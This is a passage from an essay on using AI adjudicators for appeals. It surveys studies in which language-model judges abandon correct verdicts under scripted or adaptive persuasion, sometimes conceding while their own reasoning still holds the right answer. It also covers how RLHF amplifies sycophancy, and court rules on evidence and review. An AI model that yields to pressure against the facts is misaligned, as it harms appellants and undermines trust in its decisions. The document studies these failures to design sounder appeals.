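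*chance that a right verdict changes ÷ chance that a wrong one changes = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [a / (1 − a)]*

| First verdicts that were right | If 60% of changes are corrupting | If 70% are corrupting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Right verdicts change 1.5 times as often as wrong ones | Right verdicts change 2.3 times as often |
| 60% | Both change equally often | Right verdicts change 1.6 times as often |
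| 70% | Wrong verdicts change 1.6 times as often | Both change equally often |
| 80% | Wrong verdicts change 2.7 times as often | Wrong verdicts change 1.7 times as often |

The study does not report how often the judges' first verdicts were correct. The 60% figure in an appendix comes from an invented example with five items. The results therefore do not show whether the judges could tell good challenges from bad ones fairly well or not at all.

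The scripts and the persuader can be compared without the missing figure, because the same judges faced both and so started with the same accuracy. The corrupting share rose from about 60% with the scripts to 70% with the persuader, which means the ratio in the formula grew by about half. The persuader made right verdicts more vulnerable relative to wrong ones. Part of the rise may be arithmetic, since a judge that changes every verdict has a corrupting share equal to its starting accuracy.

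Challenges also tend to add errors whatever the judge's starting accuracy. If a persuader changes 500 of 1,000 verdicts and 350 of the changes are corrupting, the judge ends with 200 more wrong verdicts. If scripted pressure changes 200 verdicts, 120 of them for the worse, it adds 40 wrong verdicts. There were a few exceptions, such as the five-point version of one safety task, where 61% of the changes after a counterargument were corrective.

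"Corrupting" a verdict here means moving it away from the label, which may be doubtful on borderline items. In one safety dataset with yes/no verdicts, claims of consensus changed 37% of verdicts on items where the human labellers had disagreed and 27% on items where they had agreed.

Arithmetic tasks avoid this problem and give the clearest evidence that models differ in how they change their minds. Huang and Zhang asked models to follow two counters through many rounds and say whether one of them ended above a threshold. A mildly worded challenge made Claude Sonnet 4.6 drop wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. It did this by working the problem out again. It showed calculations in 15% of its replies without pressure and in 70–91% under most of the civil challenges, and at least 85% of those recalculated replies reached the right answer.

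Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, when the user asserted the opposite answer. Most of its changes came without any visible calculation. Judged only by how many answers they changed, both models would seem sycophantic, although only one of them was checking its work. Letter (e) in the scan example needs that kind of check.

Other research suggests that models have some ability to tell when they should give way. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that a model was more likely to give in to a user when its original answer was wrong, probably because it was less confident in that answer. Models still abandoned a fair number of correct answers.

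### What follows for real appeals

The Meta researchers chose borderline items. When they repeated one yes/no safety task on an unfiltered sample, scripted pressure changed 12–20% of verdicts, compared with 18–29% on the borderline items. The persuaders reached about 70% on both samples. An appeals queue probably contains more borderline cases than an organisation's ordinary work, so the borderline sample may be the better guide to appeals. The unfiltered result covers only one task, but it gives little reason to think ordinary cases are safe from a capable AI opponent.

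The evidence is mixed on whether models resist challenges better in clear cases. In Huang and Zhang's moral stories, a user's contrary opinion moved models about 40 points more on cases where the model's repeated answers were divided than on cases where they all agreed. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026) found the reverse in medicine, where models changed their answers more readily on clear questions than on ambiguous diagnoses. But the clear questions were multiple-choice and the diagnoses were open-ended, so the format may explain the difference.

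Nobody gave human reviewers the same test. A tired moderator who hears that three colleagues disagree might change at least as many verdicts as the models did, so the results don't support replacing AI judges with people.

The challenges also contained little new information. A counterargument could point out something the judge had overlooked, as letter (e) does, but no challenge included a document like the clinic record in letter (a). The study therefore shows much about whether judges yield to pressure but almost nothing about whether they accept proof.

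An organisation should not expect the same 60% or 70% in its own appeals, because the share of changes that are corrupting depends partly on how many of the appealed decisions were wrong. In the earlier insurance example, 30 of 120 appeals were against wrong refusals. An adjudicator that gave in to half of all appellants, whatever they wrote, would make 15 corrective changes and 45 corrupting ones, so 75% of its changes would be corrupting. On a platform where half of the appealed decisions were wrong, the same adjudicator's figure would be 50%.

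After one message, the persuader had done no better than a scripted claim of consensus, and it pulled ahead only as the conversation went on. A platform that lets users argue with its adjudicator in an open chat therefore takes on a risk that it could mostly avoid by accepting a single written appeal. It may also help to have the adjudicator read both sides together. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi found that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when it came as a follow-up from the user than when they evaluated both arguments together.

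### Plain disagreement and claimed rank

An organisation that tests how well adjudicators resist pressure by using messages from people who claim to be lawyers or doctors can pick the wrong model, at least in law. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, asked models 180 questions, mostly on US law, and then challenged their answers without offering any legal support. Across 6,305 interactions, the models abandoned initially correct answers in 62.1% of cases. On questions with four choices, they adopted the wrong answer the challenger suggested 49.6% of the time.

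The model that best resisted claims from attorneys changed its answer on 70.7% of items when someone simply disagreed. Another model ranked second-safest on a score that gave extra weight to claimed authority, yet it kept its correct answer through a sequence of challenges on fewer than 7% of items. First-answer accuracy did not help in choosing between models either, since it was between 60% and 69% for all of them. The 62.1% figure covers only answers that were correct at first, so it cannot show how often the same challenges would have corrected a mistake.

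Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) found something similar with questions about images. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, they gave five models a wrong answer in several forms. When the challenge came in the same message as the question, the models accepted a bare statement of the wrong answer 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% for claimed authority and 40% for claimed social agreement. These figures too cover only questions that the models had first answered correctly. Even so, they suggest that any test of an adjudicator should include a blunt "the answer is B".

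Huang and Zhang found that, on their moral stories, how much a model yielded to a user who stated an opposite view was almost unrelated to how much it yielded to one who merely questioned its answer. GPT-5 mini moved 38 points when the user stated a contrary opinion and 5 points when the user mildly disputed the answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 3 and 15 points. Claude Opus 5 did not move at all. The stories have no agreed right answer, so its stability could reflect good judgement or stubbornness.

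Claims of authority can still mislead AI judges when they look like legal material. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), accuracy on a set of legal questions fell from 35.7% to 14.8% as the researchers added more misleading material. Larger models gained more from authoritative context when it was accurate, but they also lost more when it was false. An adjudicator that trusted all citations less would lose some of the benefit of accurate ones, so it has to look citations up instead.

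### Pressure over many turns

An appellant might send more than ten messages. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The simulated user held either a false factual belief or a stereotype, and made a new argument each turn. The model being tested counted as collapsed only if it asserted the user's belief as generally true in its own voice, a strict criterion that excluded partial concessions.

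| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 | Stereotypes, within 5 | Stereotypes, within 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include 2–8% of cases in which the model did not state the right position at the start. The gap between the two halves of the table may arise because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but have rarely trained them to maintain a factual claim when a user keeps disputing it. If so, an adjudicator might hold firm on a platform's hate speech rules but give way on whether a patient had six weeks of physiotherapy.

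These models were acting as assistants, and the role seems to matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst collapse rates here, but it was one of the steadiest judges in *Jagged Judges*, where it kept 79% of its verdicts. The two tests also differ in length and content, so the contrast doesn't prove that acting as a judge makes a model more resistant to pressure. The results do suggest that a good result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

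Adaptive pressure again worked better than fixed scripts. Within five turns, the simulated user got DeepSeek V4 Pro to give way on 50% of the false facts, compared with 20% for prewritten messages. Emotional messages weakened a model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20–26% for other kinds, but the simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so the difference may partly reflect timing.

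Tang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models wrote before replying. In 50–89% of the collapses they examined, depending on the model and the type of question, the reasoning still contained the correct position while the reply conceded. An organisation might therefore catch some corrupting changes by comparing its adjudicator's reasoning with its verdict. It would miss others, because pressure can distort the reasoning too. This happened often in the image study, and when Islam and colleagues restored a model's original reasoning on mathematical problems, the model returned to 79% of the answers it had given up.

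### How training produces the tendency

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then turn it into an assistant in stages called post-training. One common stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

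The leading account of sycophancy blames this stage, since the reward model can pick up the raters' taste for agreement and training can then amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the ideal case, training reweights each possible answer as follows:

*new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)*

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Agreement with false claims grows whenever agreeing answers are overrepresented among those this formula favours.

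Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a large increase in how often a model endorses false claims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model endorses a user's false claim 30% of the time, and that raters prefer the endorsement to an otherwise identical correction in 60% of comparisons. The odds of raters preferring the endorsement are 3 to 2, or 1.5. With the usual way of learning rewards from comparisons, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power β. Agreement rises from 30% to 39% at β = 1, and to 76% at β = 5. If the base model had almost never endorsed the claim, there would have been almost nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found experimentally that rewards often did favour agreement, and that the models' behaviour drifted as a result.

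Not all early studies fit this account. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models already agreed with users' opinions and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it, while Sharma and colleagues pointed to human preferences in 2023. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They tested 13 versions of small open models, from base model to finished assistant, on multiple-choice questions.

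One method separately measures, in log-odds, how strongly a claim pushes a model towards a suggested answer and how firmly the model held its own. If the claim pushes by 2, the model keeps its answer if that answer led the suggested one by 3, but changes it if the lead was only 1. A firmer model can therefore change fewer answers even though claims push it just as hard.

The models showed two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims inside the question, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. Base models mostly did not give way in conversation when a user objected to an answer they had already stated, but every post-trained version did. Post-training here included learning from example conversations as well as from preferences, so this finding does not show that human preferences alone caused the change.

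An appeal provokes the second behaviour because it begins with an objection to a stated decision. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones. The recent, larger models that Huang and Zhang tested did better on cases where they were certain, but some still gave way. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all 21 times on many of the moral stories, yet a single sentence of contrary opinion moved it by 17.5 points on those stories.

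## What appeal courts admit and how closely they review

Human judges can also give way under pressure, and courts rely on procedural rules as well as strength of character to prevent it. These rules limit what a losing party can put before the appeal judges and how freely those judges can replace the first decision with their own. Courts developed the rules for disputes with witnesses, lawyers and expensive hearings, so some suit an AI adjudicator better than others.

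### Stated grounds

In court, an appellant has to explain what was wrong with the decision. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions* (2025), govern civil cases in US federal trial courts and include a process similar to a small appeal. A magistrate judge, who assists the main trial judge, recommends how to decide part of a case. Under Rule 72(b), a party who disagrees has 14 days to file specific written objections, and the other side then has 14 days to respond. The main trial judge has to decide afresh every part that a party properly objected to.

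Letter (e) is a specific objection because it points to the waiver clause in the insurance plan. Letter (b) expresses only anger, so it gives a judge nothing to decide. The rule is harsher on people who have a good case but cannot name the error, though courts soften it a little. Under Rule 46, failing to object does not count against a party who had no opportunity to object, and Rule 51 lets a court consider a plain error in jury instructions even if nobody objected.

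An insurer could copy this with a form that asks which fact is wrong, which rule the AI misapplied and what evidence the patient has. The insurer could also be more generous than a court, because software can search the file at very little cost for errors the patient did not mention.

The other side's right to respond may be just as useful, since an appellant is usually the only party talking to an AI adjudicator. A platform could invite the user who reported a post to answer the appeal. If nobody is available, a second model could argue for keeping the first decision.

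### The closed record and fresh evidence

Appeal courts normally work from the trial record. Jamaica's Court of Appeal quotes *Halsbury's Laws of England*, a standard legal encyclopedia, for the usual rule that an appeal court, unless it orders otherwise, does not receive evidence that the lower court did not have.

The best-known exception comes from the English Court of Appeal's *Ladd v Marshall* (1954). Ladd had agreed to buy a bungalow at a controlled price of £2,500, and said he had also secretly paid the seller, Marshall, £1,000 in cash. The sale fell through and Ladd sued for the £1,000. Marshall's wife had been in the room, but she testified that she could not remember any money changing hands, and Ladd lost. After obtaining a divorce decree, she said she had lied and had seen the payment. Ladd asked the court to hear her again.

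Lord Justice Denning set three conditions for admitting fresh evidence:

- **Diligence:** the party could not have obtained the evidence for the trial with reasonable diligence.
- **Influence:** the evidence would probably have an important influence on the result, though it need not be decisive.
- **Credibility:** the evidence is apparently credible, though it need not be beyond dispute.

Ladd's application failed on credibility. A witness who admits lying needs a good explanation for the first lie, and the judges did not accept this witness's explanation that she had feared her husband. Lord Justice Hodson added that there might be no end to litigation if witnesses could come back and say they had lied last time. The Court of Appeal did not establish whether the £1,000 had changed hands. If she was telling the truth the second time, the rule left a wrong decision in place.

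The American rule is similar. Under Rule 60(b)(2), a court can reopen a final judgment for new evidence that the party could not have discovered with reasonable diligence in time to ask for a new trial. The request must come within a reasonable time, and no more than a year after the judgment. Under a decision summarised by the law firm Severson, the request fails if the party could have found the evidence earlier, even if the evidence is conclusive.

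The influence and credibility conditions concern how much the evidence proves, so they carry over to an AI adjudicator fairly well. The influence condition is easier to meet than Freiesleben and colleagues' test for overruling evidence, which requires the evidence to flip the decision. A document that raises the chance that the decision was wrong from 10% to 40% could well count as an important influence without reaching a 50% threshold for reversal. The lower bar seems right for admission, since admitting a document only means the adjudicator will weigh it.

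The diligence condition has much less to do with truth, since a verified clinic record proves as much six months after the refusal as it would have before. It exists to make parties bring their evidence the first time and to protect an opponent who has already won.

Courts have relaxed the *Ladd* test where it would produce bad results. In *Hamilton v Brodie Brittain Racing Ltd*, a 1995 case, a defendant disputed some invoices at trial without any forensic evidence and only later produced strong evidence of forgery. The appeal judges ordered a new trial, and one of them called for more flexibility about diligence when a party alleges fraud. According to Litigation Letter's *Fresh Evidence After Judgment*, the *Ladd* test is no longer binding authority under England's newer procedural rules, but courts should still consider it. Litigation Letter also reports a case in which judges admitted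 a new witness statement because the claimant had not realised at trial how much the witness mattered. Many people who appeal against an AI's decision could likewise say they had not realised how much a document they had at home mattered.

### Three intensities of review

Appeal judges also need to know how readily they may disagree with the first decision. An American rule, Rule 53(f), contains all three of the usual answers. It covers "masters", people whom a court appoints to do part of its work, such as a difficult calculation of damages.

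| Intensity | What the reviewer asks | Where Rule 53(f) uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh review | What is the right answer? | Conclusions of law and, unless the parties agree otherwise, findings of fact |
| Clear error | Is the first answer clearly mistaken? | Findings of fact, if the parties agree to this and the court approves |
| Abuse of discretion | Was the choice outside the range of reasonable ones? | Procedural rulings, unless the court has set another standard |

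When a judge has decided the facts after a full trial, Rule 52(a) makes clear error the standard on appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985) shows how much this standard matters. To hire a recreation director for the small city, a committee of four men and one woman chose a 24-year-old man with a degree in physical education over a 39-year-old schoolteacher, the only woman among the eight applicants. The trial judge found that she was better qualified and had lost the job because of her sex. The appeal judges read the same record, decided that the job was mainly about athletics, and reversed.

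The U.S. Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. An appeal court can reverse a finding of fact only if all the evidence, taken together, leaves it with a "definite and firm conviction" that there was a mistake. Both accounts of the recreation job were plausible, so the Court upheld the trial judge's finding, and it would have done the same if the judge had found the opposite.

Clear-error review is a good defence against an eloquent appellant with an evenly balanced case, but it also preserves first decisions that were plausible and wrong. Fresh review is more likely to correct those decisions, but it also gives the eloquent appellant a second hearing on everything. In a separate opinion in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, Justice Powell agreed that the appeal judges had misapplied the clear-error standard but worried that busy courts would take the case as permission to review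 carelessly. An organisation that tells a second model to reverse only clear errors runs a similar risk, because the model may approve the first decision without examining the file.

The abuse-of-discretion standard is useful where there is no single right answer. Two competent examiners might give an essay 14 and 15 out of 20, and raising the 14 to a 15 on appeal would not correct an error. If the mark was 8, or the examiner missed a page, the student has good reason to appeal. A content policy might similarly let moderators choose between a warning and a one-day suspension, but whether the post broke the policy at all deserves fresh review.

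Turning "definite and firm conviction" into a confidence score would be unwise, because models' stated probabilities are often inconsistent with their own estimates of the evidence. An organisation can instead let the kind of question determine how closely it reviews a decision, as the court rules do.

### Errors that made no difference

Under Rule 61, a court must disregard errors that do not affect a party's substantial rights, which lawyers call harmless errors. Suppose the insurer's refusal letter gives the wrong clause number, but the plan does require physiotherapy and the patient has neither done any nor qualified for the waiver. The error does not justify a new decision, because correcting it would still leave the patient without a scan.

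This rule lets the adjudicator concede a small mistake and still keep the decision. It protects against an appellant who proves such a mistake and then argues that the whole decision is unreliable, a kind of pressure that could easily sway a language model.

An AI adjudicator can test more directly than a court whether an error was harmless. A judge has to imagine what a jury would have done without the error, while an insurer using an AI adjudicator can correct the file and run the decision again. The insurer should run both the original and corrected files several times, because models sometimes change a verdict for no good reason.

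An organisation could also abuse the harmless-error rule. An insurer might send a refusal without reasons and then argue that the patient would have lost anyway. That error is hard to call harmless, because the patient had no chance to find a document that might have won the appeal.

An error can also be harmless to one patient and serious for the next. If the insurer's AI overlooks the waiver clause, it probably does so for everyone. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, sees an advantage in using AI for government decisions because correcting a shared algorithm changes every case it handles afterwards, while correcting one of thousands of human officials does little for the rest of the system. That benefit depends on the organisation recording the error and fixing its cause, even when the appeal that revealed it fails. Earlier cases also need attention, because correcting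 the model does not reopen them.

### Another decision-maker and written reasons

Under Rule 72(b), objections to a magistrate judge's recommendation go to a different person, the main trial judge. But a request to reopen a judgment under Rule 60 normally goes back to the court that gave it, often to the same judge. When a new judge takes over an unfinished trial, Rule 63 requires that judge to certify familiarity with the record. At a party's request, the new judge must also recall witnesses whose testimony is important and disputed, if they can testify again without undue burden.

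A different decision-maker helps a sound appeal because that person has no earlier answer to defend. It also weakens pressure aimed at the first decision-maker. With an AI, it is less clear what counts as a different decision-maker. A new session of the same model has not seen the argument in the old one, but it has the same training and so probably many of the same blind spots. An updated model might reach another result for reasons unrelated to the appeal. Caputo would require government agencies to give notice when an update materially changes outcomes or the factors behind them, reasoning that a changed model can amount to a changed rule.

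Written reasons make the other rules usable. Rule 52(a) requires a judge who decides a case without a jury to state the findings of fact and the conclusions of law separately. A refusal of the scan would likewise state separately that the file shows no physiotherapy and that the plan requires six weeks of it. The patient could then see that a clinic record would answer the first statement and a waiver clause would answer the second.

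An adjudicator should also answer the appellant's grounds in its reasons on appeal. To answer letter (e), it must say whether the waiver clause exists and whether the file mentions the weakness. To reverse because of letter (c), it must name the part of the plan that makes the specialist's standing relevant, and the plan has no such part. A model could still invent a justification, but an invented clause is easier to catch than an unexplained change of mind.

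The trial judge in *Ladd* gave such a brief judgment that the appeal judges, at the request of both sides, asked him what he had meant. He said he suspected that Ladd and a friend had made up the claim after the sale fell through. If an insurer asks a model the next day why it refused a scan, the model may generate an explanation on the spot, so the insurer should keep the reasons, documents and model version from the time of the decision.

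### The five letters under court rules

The table applies these rules to the five letters about the scan. The middle column uses the strict diligence condition. The last column shows what happens if the insurer allows new evidence in a first appeal.

| Letter | Strict court rules | New evidence allowed on a first appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Clinic record | Fails, because the patient could have sent it the first time | Succeeds if the record is genuine |
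| (b) Anger | Fails, because it gives no ground | Fails, though the insurer can ask for a record |
| (c) The specialist's high standing | Fails, because it would change nothing under the plan | Fails |
| (d) Letter (c) for the fourth time | Fails for the same reason | Fails |
| (e) The waiver clause | Succeeds on the existing file | Succeeds |

The strict rules block all three unsound letters, but they also block letter (a), which contains the strongest proof. The patient would fare better if the clinic had already sent the record and the insurer had mislaid it, because Rule 60(a) lets a court correct an oversight whenever it finds one, without asking about diligence.

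Letter (e) succeeds because the meaning of the plan gets fresh review and the doctor's request already mentions the weakness. It would be less likely to succeed if the AI had considered the waiver and found that the weakness was not growing. That would be a finding of fact, which stands under clear-error review unless it is clearly mistaken.

### How open the first appeal should be

The diligence condition makes more sense after a trial than after an automated refusal. By the end of a trial, both sides have had months to collect evidence and usually a lawyer to tell them what matters. Before the automated refusal, the patient's doctor had only filled in a form. The patient may have learned about the physiotherapy requirement from the refusal and, without a lawyer, may not know that a clinic record would help. In those circumstances, it is unfair to reject the record because the patient could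 have sent it earlier.

Courts are more open to new evidence at earlier stages. The main trial judge who considers objections to a magistrate judge's recommendation may receive further evidence, and so may a judge who acts on a master's report. The *Ladd* conditions also do not apply everywhere. *Conditions for new evidence on appeal*, a digest of English cases, quotes Sir John Donaldson's 1984 remark that *Ladd* "has as such no place" in public-law proceedings, which concern decisions by public bodies. An insurer's first appeal looks much more like these proceedings than like an appeal after a full trial.

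The usual reply, which Hodson makes, is that an open record leads to endless filing. FindLaw's *Knopp v. Wells Fargo Bank* describes a man who had lost in the trial court and on appeal. A week after the trial court received the appeal court's formal order, he moved to reopen the case in a filing of about 480 pages, including exhibits. Almost anyone can now produce a filing of that length with a language model.

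Reading 480 pages takes an AI adjudicator little compute, which weakens part of this objection. But someone may still have to ring the clinic to verify a record, and in a dispute between two people the other side has to answer each new document. More pages also give the appellant more chances to mislead or wear down the model. An open record may also encourage careless first requests, since people lose nothing by leaving evidence out at first.

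The best compromise is probably to name the missing evidence in the refusal and let the patient send anything relevant in one appeal. The diligence condition would apply only after that. By then the patient would know what the insurer needs, so failing to send it would be a better reason to refuse another hearing.

Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins, proposes this kind of notice for government benefits. The usual form letter cites obscure criteria and leaves claimants unsure why they lost or what evidence would help. A language model could cheaply write an individual explanation instead. In his example, a person refused disability benefits learns that the medical evidence did not rule out sedentary work. They also learn which jobs the agency thinks they can still do and what an appeal would have to show. The model could also explain the deadlines and steps of an appeal to people who cannot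 afford a lawyer. It would have to avoid advising them whether to appeal, because that could count as practising law without a licence. Caputo admits that the line between explaining and advising is blurry, but court self-help centres already work with it.

His legal argument draws on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case which held that the procedure a person is due depends partly on the stakes and the risk of a wrong decision. A clear explanation lowers that risk because the claimant can spot a mistake and challenge it on appeal. Private insurers and platforms generally have no such constitutional duty, but the practical argument applies to them too.

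The agency could also write explanations that discourage people from appealing, or the model could generate a reason that played no part in the decision. Caputo suggests that explanations cite specific evidence, that someone check the citations against the record, and that agencies test whether the stated factors change the system's decisions in similar cases.

Caputo is wary of relying on explanations when courts review an agency's use of AI, because they may show only that the agency can give a convincing account. This is in some tension with his enthusiasm for giving explanations to claimants, but the two uses are different. A court assessing whether a system works needs evidence of how it behaves across many cases, while a patient needs a reason that can be checked and disputed. If the insurer says the file contains no physiotherapy record, the patient can show that it does, regardless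 of what happened inside the model.

### Deference to a machine's first decision

The U.S. Supreme Court gave several reasons for deferring to trial judges. They see and hear the witnesses and have experience in finding facts. Repeating their work would take a lot of resources and add little accuracy, and the parties have already put their effort into persuading the first judge. The deference extends even to findings that rest only on documents, so it does not depend entirely on the judge having seen the witnesses.

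Most of these reasons are weaker when an AI made the first decision from a file. The second decision-maker can read everything the first one read, often with the same skill, and rereading takes little effort. The patient usually hasn't tried to persuade the first adjudicator, because the appeal is the first chance to argue. Some deference may still make sense where the file leaves something out, as when an examiner heard a student speak or an inspector visited a damaged house.

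Fresh review can reduce accuracy when appeal judges have less access to the evidence than the trial judge had. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trial judge who saw the witnesses gets 85% of the disputed facts right, and appeal judges who read the transcript would get 75% right. If the appeal judges always substituted their own findings, wrong findings would rise from 150 to 250 in every 1,000. An AI that reads the same file twice should be about equally accurate both times, so fresh review should not reduce accuracy. If the appeal also supplies a clinic record or points to an overlooked clause, the second reading should be more accurate, provided the AI is not swayed by the pressure that comes with the appeal.

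But fresh review without anything new leaves the outcome partly to chance. If verdicts changed without good reason as often as in *Jagged Judges*, reviewing 1,000 unchanged files would reverse 20 to 90 yes/no decisions. If the second set of decisions is only as accurate as the first, half of those reversals would turn a correct decision into a wrong one. People whom the insurer rightly refused would then have a good reason to appeal, since they might win by chance.

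A light form of deference would prevent much of this. The second adjudicator would decide the case afresh, but would reverse the first decision only if it could name the fact, document or rule that the decision got wrong, and another person or system could confirm the error. Letters (a) and (e) easily meet that requirement. A random change of mind would not lead to a reversal unless the model invented an error and the check missed it.

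A person's signature on the first decision is a weak reason to defer to it more on appeal. In *Anderson*, the trial judge had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft detailed findings. The U.S. Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but held that even those findings count as the judge's own and get the usual deference. Extending that rule to a reviewer who approves an AI's draft in ten seconds would give the draft the deference due to a person's judgement. Caputo recommends watching for reviewers who approve recommendations too fast to have read them or who never override one, and requiring them to give their own reasons when the stakes are highest.

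Caputo proposes that courts reviewing government agencies replace deference to expertise with "deference to audit". An agency would document how its AI system works, test whether it makes errors or can be fooled, monitor it in use and get independent verification. Courts would then presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. People could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but a general complaint that AI is untrustworthy would not be enough.

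A good audit is a better basis for deference than unmeasured expertise, but it needs care in an individual appeal because the starting odds already include it. If an audit finds that 95% of an insurer's refusals are right, the odds that a given refusal was wrong are 1 to 19. A verified clinic record with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises those odds to 20 to 19, or a 51% chance that the refusal was wrong. That is just enough to reverse it if wrongly reversing and wrongly upholding do equal harm. An adjudicator that then demanded a clear error because the system had passed its audit would be counting the audit twice.

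## Separating facts from tone and hardship

Real appeal letters are rarely as clear as the five about the scan. A patient who has done the physiotherapy may mention it once, halfway through three furious pages. An insurer that wants the physiotherapy, but not the anger, to affect the decision has to separate the facts from the tone before anyone decides the appeal.

### Turning a letter into claims and exhibits

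An intake step for the scan could work like this:

1. The patient fills in a form modelled on court objections, naming the wrong finding, the rule and the proof. The rule can stay blank, since few people know the clauses of their plan, and a final box leaves room to write freely.
2. A language model turns the free text into a list of claims and exhibits. A claim is a single statement that is either true or false, such as "the patient completed six weeks of physiotherapy". An exhibit is a document that the patient offers as proof.
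3. The patient confirms the list or corrects it.
4. The adjudicator receives the original file and whichever claims and exhibits the rules allow to count. It does not receive the letter.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has parties check its AI Arbitrator's summaries in two rounds. Parties first correct the summaries of their own submissions, which the AAA says happens before the human arbitrator receives the submissions. They then comment on a second set, which covers both sides' positions and the key issues and includes a timeline. The AAA gives no figure for how often the summaries are wrong or how often the parties notice. Companies in a construction dispute are also probably better at checking a summary than a patient in pain.

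Shortening a letter can remove the details needed to check a claim. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026) guards against this with rules for extracting evidence from an argument, which cut greetings and rhetorical build-up but keep the source of a reported finding and the scope of a statistic. Suppose a patient writes, "My physiotherapist tested my left leg on 4 May and it was weaker than in April." The summary "the patient has a weak leg" omits who the insurer could call and that the weakness is getting worse, which the waiver requires.

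A summary can also make a claim sound more certain than it was. "I think I went about six times" may turn into "the patient attended six sessions". So each entry should quote the words it came from and show whether anyone has verified the claim.

### Emotional stories and fixed thresholds

The insurer would need fewer of these safeguards if AI adjudicators already ignored emotional stories. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether they do, using eight models and nine invented cases, each with written rules and a single correct decision.

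| Domain | One of the rules | Cases and correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade appeals | An appeal over 24 hours late needs outside verification | No documents: refuse. A roommate's letter: refuse. A system log of a failed upload: approve |
| Loans | The credit score must reach 680 | Score of 672: refuse. Good score but too much debt: refuse. Score of 695 and little debt: approve |
| Emergency triage | Blood oxygen below 92% means priority | 96%: wait. 98%: wait. 89%: priority |

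For the loan applicant with a score of 672, one version of the application included a vivid story about insecure housing and personal danger. Another replaced the story with a neutral passage of about the same length, on a subject such as a botanical garden. A third changed the score to 700, which made approval the correct decision. The researchers used stories of three emotional strengths, in both eloquent and broken prose. They ran each combination 20 times per model and collected 16,564 valid answers.

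The emotional stories lowered approvals by 0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral text (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). The most intense stories had no more effect than the mildest. Only Mistral-7B showed a clear shift. Its approval rate fell by 2.6 points, possibly because many of its answers were missing.

When Chun and Elkins paired each emotional version with its neutral twin, the decisions differed in only 2.9% of pairs, so the near-zero average did not conceal many changes in opposite directions. The emotional version received the more favourable decision in 88 of the pairs that differed and the less favourable one in 106, which looks like chance.

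The models may have ignored the stories only because they were told to. To test this, the researchers dropped that instruction and relabelled the story as an "applicant statement". Approvals rose by 1.0 point (−2.5 to +4.6). The rules still called hardship stories inadmissible, so another test deleted those rules too and put the story among the facts of the case. Approvals then rose by 2.4 points (−1.1 to +5.8). That estimate is below the 3 points the researchers regard as negligible, but the interval extends above it, so an increase of up to 58 approvals per 1,000 applications remains plausible.

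### When the decisive fact changed

A model that refused everyone would also be unaffected by emotional stories. The versions with a changed fact test for this, and their results are much less reassuring. Models gave the correct decision in 82.2% of runs overall. They were correct in 97–100% of runs on four loan and triage cases, but in only 44.1% and 55.3% on two grade appeals that depended on documentation. The overall figure is therefore very sensitive to the mix of cases, and would have been about 74% if half of them had been like those two grade appeals.

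The 44.1% comes from the case of a student who appealed 48 hours after an exam deadline with no documents. The changed facts should have turned the refusal into an approval, but more than half the time they did not, so sound appeals were refused. The 55.3% comes from the case of the student with the log of a failed upload, whose original appeal was sound. By the study's definition, the changed facts should have made refusal correct, so the errors in that case were probably approvals that the rules did not support.

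The rules may be partly to blame. For late appeals, they list a medical note and a dean's letter as examples of outside verification, but they don't mention system logs. They also require the finished assignment or a dated draft that shows "substantial progress". When a model refuses a student who has a log but no draft, its decision may fit the rules better than the answer key does, but the student still loses because nobody wrote down that a log counts.

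Resistance to emotion also didn't predict how well a model responded to facts. The stories shifted Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3 by the same 1.1 points, but Grok responded correctly to changed facts 66.4% of the time and DeepSeek 94.8%. A university that tested only for emotional influence would have rated the two models equal.

Emotion may also have more influence when rules are vague. Chun and Elkins added a case in which a student had finished 40% of an assignment, so whether this counted as "substantial progress" was debatable. The emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points on average, and by 36.8 points for Grok. The result is only suggestive, because the interval for the average ran from −1.5 to +17.9 and this was the largest shift among many comparisons. A loan applicant who barely met every threshold was approved every time, with or without the story.

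### Jurors and judges

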